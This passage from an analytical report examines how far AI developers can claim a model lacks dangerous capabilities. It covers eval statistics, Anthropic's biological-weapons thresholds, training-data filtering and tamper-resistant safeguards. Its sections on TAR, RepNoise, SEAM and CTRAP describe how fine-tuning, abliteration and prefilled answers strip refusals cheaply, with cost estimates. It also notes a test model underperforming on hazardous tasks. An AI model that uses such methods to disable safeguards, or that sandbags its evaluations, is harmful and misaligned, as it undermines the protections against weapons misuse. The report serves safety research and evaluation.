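p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The same rule limits what a perfect refusal score can show.

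| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 at using browser flaws to run its own code, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, someone who had the model try ten similar flaws would have about an even chance of at least one success.

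The 7% bound is too low because the 41 trials were not independent. Every flaw was in the software that runs JavaScript in one browser, so a single missing skill could explain many of the failures. If the 41 flaws tested only five distinct skills, they would amount to five trials, and the bound would rise to 45%. Making ten attempts at each flaw would not produce 410 independent trials either, since a model tends to fail the same task in the same way.

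A larger problem is that benchmark tasks are not a random sample of real attacks. The formula applies to further tasks from the same pool as the test. Testers fill that pool with tasks they can grade, whereas attackers look for weak targets and abandon difficult ones. A model that never breaks into a well-maintained browser might often break into a neglected server. Estimating the success rate of real attacks from the benchmark result requires information about the targets.

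A model's failure on every test task is most persuasive when the tasks are clearly easier than the dangerous activity itself. If a model can't find a flaw planted in a short program, even with unlimited attempts, the developer hardly needs statistics to argue that it can't attack a power grid. But only weak models fail tasks this easy, and one model's failure is little evidence that the next will fail too. GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, did build complete attacks on the same browser software.

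### Anthropic and known weapons

Anthropic's assessments of biological risk show how the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability stops being credible as models improve. In 2025 its policy required stronger protection for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far below" that threshold, though it had already improved on some tasks that stand in for making biological weapons.

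Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because the company could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to give significant help with such weapons, despite many tests, including trials with human participants, expert probing and extended virology tasks. It had not found that the model could give such help, either. In the inequality, s had risen until the remaining gap was no larger than the uncertainty about e and t. Anthropic observed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released Opus 4 with its ordinary safeguards.

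Since then, Anthropic has mostly stopped arguing that its strongest models lack this capability. Its policy now calls the lower threshold CB-1, which a model reaches if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model reaches the threshold. Mythos 5.1 gets the same protections anyway, because it is generally more capable than models that the company already treats as having reached it.

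A weaker version of the claim is still credible for smaller models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only "limited" help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain.

When a developer can no longer claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, safety depends on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, so a claim that the model lacks an ability would have to be true of both or neither. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

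Safeguards can also lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months from May 2025. The lapse would not have mattered if the models had been incapable of helping with such weapons.

### Anthropic and novel weapons

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic still claimed that a dangerous capability was missing. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The only current protection it listed against this danger was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. It rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

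The company updated this threshold, now called CB-2, in a second risk report in August. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could save such a team a great deal of time without replacing a specialist, so "not over the CB-2 threshold" is less reassuring than February's statement that the model gave no such help.

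Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The company had experts try to plan catastrophic attacks with a version of the model without safeguards and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody considered it comparable to a world-leading expert. The model produced few new ideas, presented guesses as figures and made mistakes that only experienced users caught.

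Some of these weaknesses may have come from the test itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the calibration problems may be worse in the version without safeguards, and that this version occasionally refused or underperformed on hazardous tasks. If so, the testers measured a somewhat less capable model than a thief could eventually make from the same weights.

Another exercise came closer to contradicting the conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely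 overcome their lack of expertise. However, the graders judged written plans, and the specialists weren't necessarily among the world's best.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. It also estimates that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it was.

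In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new exercise in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but wants to know what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

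That criticism is fair. The claim still looks right for Mythos 5.2, but it depends on the model's poor judgement and lack of originality, which are hard to measure and developers are trying to fix. Without a published standard for what result would cross the threshold, outsiders can't tell how far below it the model is.

### The trial with 153 novices

Few experiments have tested whether AI helps inexperienced people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic,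 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety filters.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

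The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a real one because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The result bears on Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 because participants could use that model, among others. Most participants were undergraduates, the kind of people the lower threshold describes. The trial suggests that novices gained less from such models than the models' test scores implied. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary. A doubling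 of success on a typical task remained plausible, and the policy doesn't define "significant" help precisely enough to settle whether that would qualify.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial also left out tasks that would hold back a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project.

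It didn't test trained people either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientist can spot a model's wrong answer and ask a better question, which many of the novices couldn't do.

For a model released in late 2026, the trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. It can't support a claim that the new model gives novices little help, because models have improved and people have become better at using them. To make that claim, a developer would need to repeat the trial with the new model and considerably more participants. The results might also come too late to guide a release. This trial ended in August 2025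 and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6.

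## Claiming that dangerous knowledge was kept out of training

A developer whose models keep improving will probably lose the missing-capability claim eventually, as Anthropic did for known weapons. One way to keep it is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the inequality s + e + g < t, this should lower s, the model's score. It should also make g, the ability that other people add later, harder to increase, because an attacker would have to teach the model the subject instead of only removing its refusals.

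Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training has so far worked much better for biology than for hacking. In the most thorough public experiment, models trained without certain biology texts withstood far more retraining than models that researchers had tried to protect after training. When Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model kept most of its hacking ability.

### How filters work

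A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. The filter that needs the least computing searches each document for words on a list. It is crude, since a word such as "pathogen" appears in nursing textbooks as well as in papers on biological weapons. A trained classifier, often a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, uses the whole passage, so it makes fewer such mistakes but needs more computing for each document. Developers can combine the two by running the classifier only on documents that the word search flags.

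Either kind of filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). Because dangerous documents are rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct removals. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of the removed documents are harmless. Many of these are likely to be ordinary science on neighbouring topics, which doctors and biologists would want the model to know.

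The filter also misses 50 dangerous documents, and these matter because the same fact often appears in several places. If a fact appears in n documents, and each has an independent chance q of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one copy stays in the data is

P(fact remains) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Documents containing the fact | Filter misses 5% of them | Developer removes a random half |
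|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

A model may need to see a fact more than once to learn it, so these figures probably overstate what it retains. But a filter that misses one copy of a fact tends to miss others too. For example, an English word list would let through every copy written in another language.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. They say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

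More precise filters, such as those that remove individual tokens, could reduce the loss of good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur inside harmless documents, so discarding whole documents removes too much.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The models shared a design but differed in training data, so the researchers could measure the effect of filtering directly.

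For the first stage of filtering, the researchers built a word list by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained enough of these terms to be suspicious. For the second stage, the researchers trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. This stage used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

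The stricter of the team's two versions removed everything the word search flagged, without using the classifier. The milder one used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, a phase with more specialised text that developers often call mid-training. In that phase, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used the biology questions from WMDP, the test used in the safety gap study. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, without comparing the options.

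On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

They then compared filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes dangerous subjects. They chose circuit breaking because earlier work had found it among the most tamper-resistant methods.

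| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Showed less dangerous knowledge than the unprotected model | Showed less still |
| Answers judged separately | About chance | Slightly more knowledge than the filtered model |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| After fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Withstood up to 10,000 steps | Less resistant |
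| With the answer in a supplied passage | Answered well | Often failed to use it |
| With the passage, after fine-tuning | Protection failed | Protection failed |

For the fine-tuning attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model twice on the same 24,453 documents, 305 million tokens in total. Other researchers had consistently undone earlier protections within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over those protections at more than tenfold.

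One kind of attack, which altered the filtered models' internal activity, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. It failed when the models had to judge each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that it brought out test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology.

Even a tenfold improvement can be cheap to overcome if the original figure was very low. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor, it cost about $136, roughly a ninth of the cost of stripping GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

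O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. They suggest that the data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. This difficulty is plausible for a lone amateur, but it is weaker protection against a group with its own biologists, which could also publish a copy of the model retrained on the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to its effect on a model.

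The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP questions, so there was limited knowledge for the filter to prevent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites encouraging work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

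O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by mixing deliberately false biology into the training data, expecting it to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### Information supplied from outside

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

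Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering helped. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes confining unwanted knowledge to particular weights and then deleting those weights, predicts that its own method would have the same weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is a good answer when the danger lies in a single fact that anyone can look up and understand, but it is less convincing when someone needs to know which of several hundred papers matters, or how to adapt a method from one of them. A capable agent might do that work even if it had not been trained on the field. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, web browsing was one of the main reasons the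 biology scores rose.

A filtering claim should cover only knowledge stored in the weights, unless the developer has also tested the model with search. This limit matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can connect a private copy to a search engine or a folder of papers.

On a hosted service, the same property can be useful. The provider could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database open only to trusted researchers. A vaccine laboratory would then get help that an anonymous customer would not, and someone who stole only the weights would not get the database.

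### OpenAI's result with gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but found little sign of a benefit. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether filtering had reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not gone through the same filtering. They removed refusals from both models in the same way before comparing them. If filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict. It did not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

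The result is limited evidence against filtering in general, because halving a dataset is very different from removing every document on a subject. A fact that appears in ten documents will almost certainly survive a random cut of one half, as the table of surviving copies shows. The halving is the difference the researchers describe between the two models, so the comparison mainly tests that and provides little evidence about the filter for weapons material. o4-mini is also a different model, so other differences in training could have hidden a modest effect.

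Wallace and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might not gain much by putting the biology data back if halving it made so little difference. This could hold for general biology but not for the specific hazardous documents, which they did not try to restore.

### Fields, facts and skills

Casper and colleagues compare these and other experiments and find that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not.

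A likely explanation is that a niche topic shares most of its vocabulary, methods and background with text that stays in the data. Language models can sometimes infer a missing fact from hints scattered across many documents. Even when they can't, a model that has learned the rest of virology may need only a few examples to fill a small gap, while one that has learned no virology has to start with the basics. Removing all of virology therefore gives more protection, but it also makes the model of little use to people developing vaccines.

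Filtering seems to do little against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Two teams that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. A developer who has filtered out weapons biology therefore can't assume that the model will be more likely to refuse harmful requests.

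Hacking poses a different problem, because so much of it is ordinary programming. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, try something and interpret the error. A model learns to do all of this by fixing bugs. A developer can remove articles about attacks, but can't remove the underlying skills without making the model a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list filtering such entangled abilities as an open question. A few months later, Moonshot tried such filtering on a very large model.

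### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what open models can do.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training continued. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general mid-training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

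Neither stage is pretraining. The launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it could still retain whatever Kimi K3 learned about security during pretraining. The claim is therefore weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data from the beginning.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Moonshot also tested a version it had trained with the security data left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds scores for two other open models.

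| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, but an attacker cares about successes, and the released model still succeeded about nine tenths as often as it would have with the data. Given 100 such flaws, it would exploit 81 instead of 90 or 91. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor by 48 points without the security data and would have improved by 57 with it, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain.

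Even that effect may be partly chance. The four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the removal made a difference of two tasks, which is too few to show that it had any effect. The test could also have had 42 or 63 tasks, which could produce the same percentages, but with 42 the difference would still be only four tasks.

Moonshot nevertheless deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Few developers train a second version of a large model to measure what their filtering achieved. Without the 90.5% figure, readers could have assumed that the 81% reflected a much larger reduction.

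### The British test of the released model

In AISI's December 2026 test, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated company networks (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus software; attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 20 of 23 steps | Completed 2 of 10, averaging 19 steps |
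| Harder version; attacker starts outside with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, reaching step 21 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known weaknesses | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's service. Kimi refused nothing in AISI's test, although it turned down almost every direct request for harmful help in FAR.AI's test. Each successful attack cost about $42.

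These results can't show how much the data removal achieved, because AISI didn't have the version with the security data. The test also didn't cover writing exploits, the skill Moonshot measured. With ten attempts on each of the first two networks, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the models.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data did not make Kimi K3.1 Pro incapable of serious attacks. Without any fine-tuning, it broke into a small company's network in four of 20 attempts, so a developer could not cite the removal to claim that the model can't do this. The test networks had no active defenders, and the first two contained planted weaknesses, so a real attack could be harder.

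The third network better supports a claim that something is missing, but zero successes in 12 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The failure also can't be attributed to filtering, because Mythos 5 failed too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed the same network in every run they finished, so an open model may well do so soon.

### Questions to ask about a filtering claim

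Anyone judging a filtering claim should first ask how the same model scores when trained without the filter, because a low score may only mean that the model is small or poorly trained. The developers of Evo 2, a biology model trained on genomes instead of text, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody can tell how much of the lost ability they recovered, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* addresses this problem by training models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering.

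Training a second full-sized model for comparison is expensive, but a developer can compare smaller models or repeat only the later stages of training, as Moonshot did. The developer should also state what it removed and how. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none gave precise details of the method, the amount removed or the results.

The most useful measure of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability is the amount of training a filtered model needs to match an otherwise identical unfiltered one, together with the effort of finding the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use a measure of this kind in *DETER*. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting such text. Their one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical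 text to catch up as a model with filtering alone. Medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and predicting medical papers is not the same as helping someone with a weapon, but a claim in this form shows what an attacker would need to restore the ability. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show this, because it covers the two versions only as Moonshot trained them.

The developer should then repeat the test with a search engine and a collection of relevant papers. It should compare the results with those of people who have the same search engine and papers but no model, since the claim is about what the model adds. If the filtered model helps a novice nearly as much as the unfiltered one does, the filter has made little practical difference, however low the filtered model scores from memory.

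Finally, outsiders need access to the test. Moonshot's test is internal, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required running the attacker's own code. In the British and American government test, which NIST published, the same model never managed to run such code through any of 41 browser flaws. Both results can be correct, since the targets and hints differed, but they give opposite impressions of the model. A developer may have good reason not to publish working attack exercises. It can still give them to a government institute or another trusted tester, along with the filtered and unfiltered models, and let that tester report the difference.

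## Claiming that safeguards resist tampering

Once a model has learned dangerous material, its developer can't filter that material out without retraining the model from scratch. But the developer can try to train the finished model so that it keeps refusing, or so that dangerous knowledge stays suppressed, when someone attacks the weights. If that works, the developer can claim that the released model resists tampering.

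Developers and researchers usually state claims of tamper resistance in training steps. In each step, the attacker's software runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly. A claim that a defence "withstands 5,000 steps" is weaker than it sounds, because that much training can cost less than $100 and outside testers have often broken such defences with far less training.

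### Three kinds of defence

Unlearning methods are meant to suppress particular knowledge in a finished model. RepNoise, for example, pushes the internal activity that harmful text produces towards random noise, so that an attacker can recover little harmful information from it. Most unlearning methods also train the model on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

A second approach is to train the model against simulated tampering. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, checks how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will be safer.

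Self-destructing designs allow the attack but try to ruin the model it produces. SEAM adjusts the weights so that any training step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to print an error message in ordinary conversation.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences and finds the same weakness in all of them. Each prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few steps or changes the weights only slightly, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

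### How TAR works

The best-known method that simulates attacks is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It searches for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E_A[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack A, and E_A is the average over many such attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe. When the aim is to suppress weapons knowledge, safe means that the attacked model remains as unsure as possible about the next word of a dangerous text. L_retain rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text drifts from the original. The two λ values set the weight of each goal.

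TAR first applies unlearning and then runs 750 rounds of this training, each with a simulated 64-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%, to measure how much each stage contributed.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
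| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Unlearning and simulated attacks | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Unlearning alone looked as good as the full method until someone attacked the model. A developer who reports only the score before an attack therefore has no evidence that the safeguard resists tampering. The simulated attacks greatly improved resistance, but the full method lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 13 points.

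TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### The retests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and the biology version of TAR. RepNoise's creators had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's creators had reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues tested the published models and used only the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to withstand.

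| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training examples and try five times | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The best run of each of three attacks scored above 60%; the published scores were near chance for two and about 45% for the third |
| Use standard training software | Attacks succeeded more often and more consistently | Attacks were generally more stable and successful |
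| Ask the questions in a chat format | Not tested | An early version rose from about 25% to over 45% without any attack |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour | Much of the hazardous knowledge returned |

The first row is the most damaging because the attack hardly changed. RepNoise's original test code always presented the examples in the same order, so the tests showed only one of many possible outcomes. An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. An MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that one attack could succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

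The last row casts doubt on the term "unlearning". Harmless text can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, showed no change after fine-tuning on harmless text.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The newer version of TAR often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test TAR's creators had used, fell by only about 11 points. It also complied with harmful requests outside biology more often than the original model.

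The average obscured another weakness. The TAR paper reported the mean result across 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two attacks used a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and adjusts a small set of added weights, and both succeeded. The paper disclosed this failure, but it barely affected the average.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that, because of a software fault, their tests had always presented examples in an order the model had already seen in training. After they fixed it, the model resisted consistently for 500 steps, with variable results at 1,000. They also traced the chat-format problem to biology text that had slipped into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They still considered TAR a large improvement on earlier methods, and it was against many of the attacks they tried. But the number of steps for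 which a developer could safely promise resistance had fallen by a factor of ten.

### Longer attacks

An attacker can also keep training. Zloczower and colleagues built six of the fifteen defences into four models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

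All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. For Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference, as the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

Self-destruct defenses didn't reliably ruin the models either. When a model called Zephyr was protected with CTRAP, training it at the highest learning rate raised its harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, while its score on general tests fell only from 57% to 50%.

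One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, which never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness. However, the defended model scored only 43% on the general tests before the attack, compared with 66% for the undefended version, so an attacker would probably start with a different model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and can't say whether VAA would withstand a longer one.

Developers can respond by simulating longer attacks during training, which made TAR resist tampering for longer. But they have to choose how long an attack to simulate before release, and an attacker can then examine the weights and train for longer.

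### Cheaper kinds of tampering

Attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the refusal version of TAR and the self-destructing SEAM against abliteration and supplying the opening words of an answer. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of their three tests.

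| Model | No attack | Opening words supplied | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM made the model look safer before abliteration but failed against abliteration itself. Abliteration also didn't trigger SEAM's self-destruction, which responds to harmful training. The model's general knowledge score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%.

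These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. But ten versions, chosen in advance using separate questions, achieved on average 85% of the rate for all 96.

TAR's lower figure is weak evidence of resistance. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, using the same base model and test questions, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. The TAR version in the table had also lost about 20 points on general knowledge.

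*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one with safety built into pretraining. Manipulating the models' prompts or internal activity substantially increased harmful answers without further training.

Developers could add these attacks to the simulations, as Kuo and colleagues did with a method they call ART. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% on the ordinary model to 67%, and the success rate of fine-tuning from about 77% to 43%. This is a real improvement, but abliteration still succeeds on two thirds of requests, so the defence is not a security boundary. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will have to remove the harmful knowledge itself, because a model that only refuses to share it can still be made to share it.

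### From steps to dollars

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. They write that when outsiders test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

Part of that gap may come from the units. Training on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps at 8 examples per step, but only about 156 at 64 per step. A claim that gives only the number of steps or only the number of examples is hard to compare with others.

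Money is a better unit, because it can be set against an attacker's budget. The cost of an attack is roughly

cost = runs × steps × hours per step × processors × hourly price + data + labour

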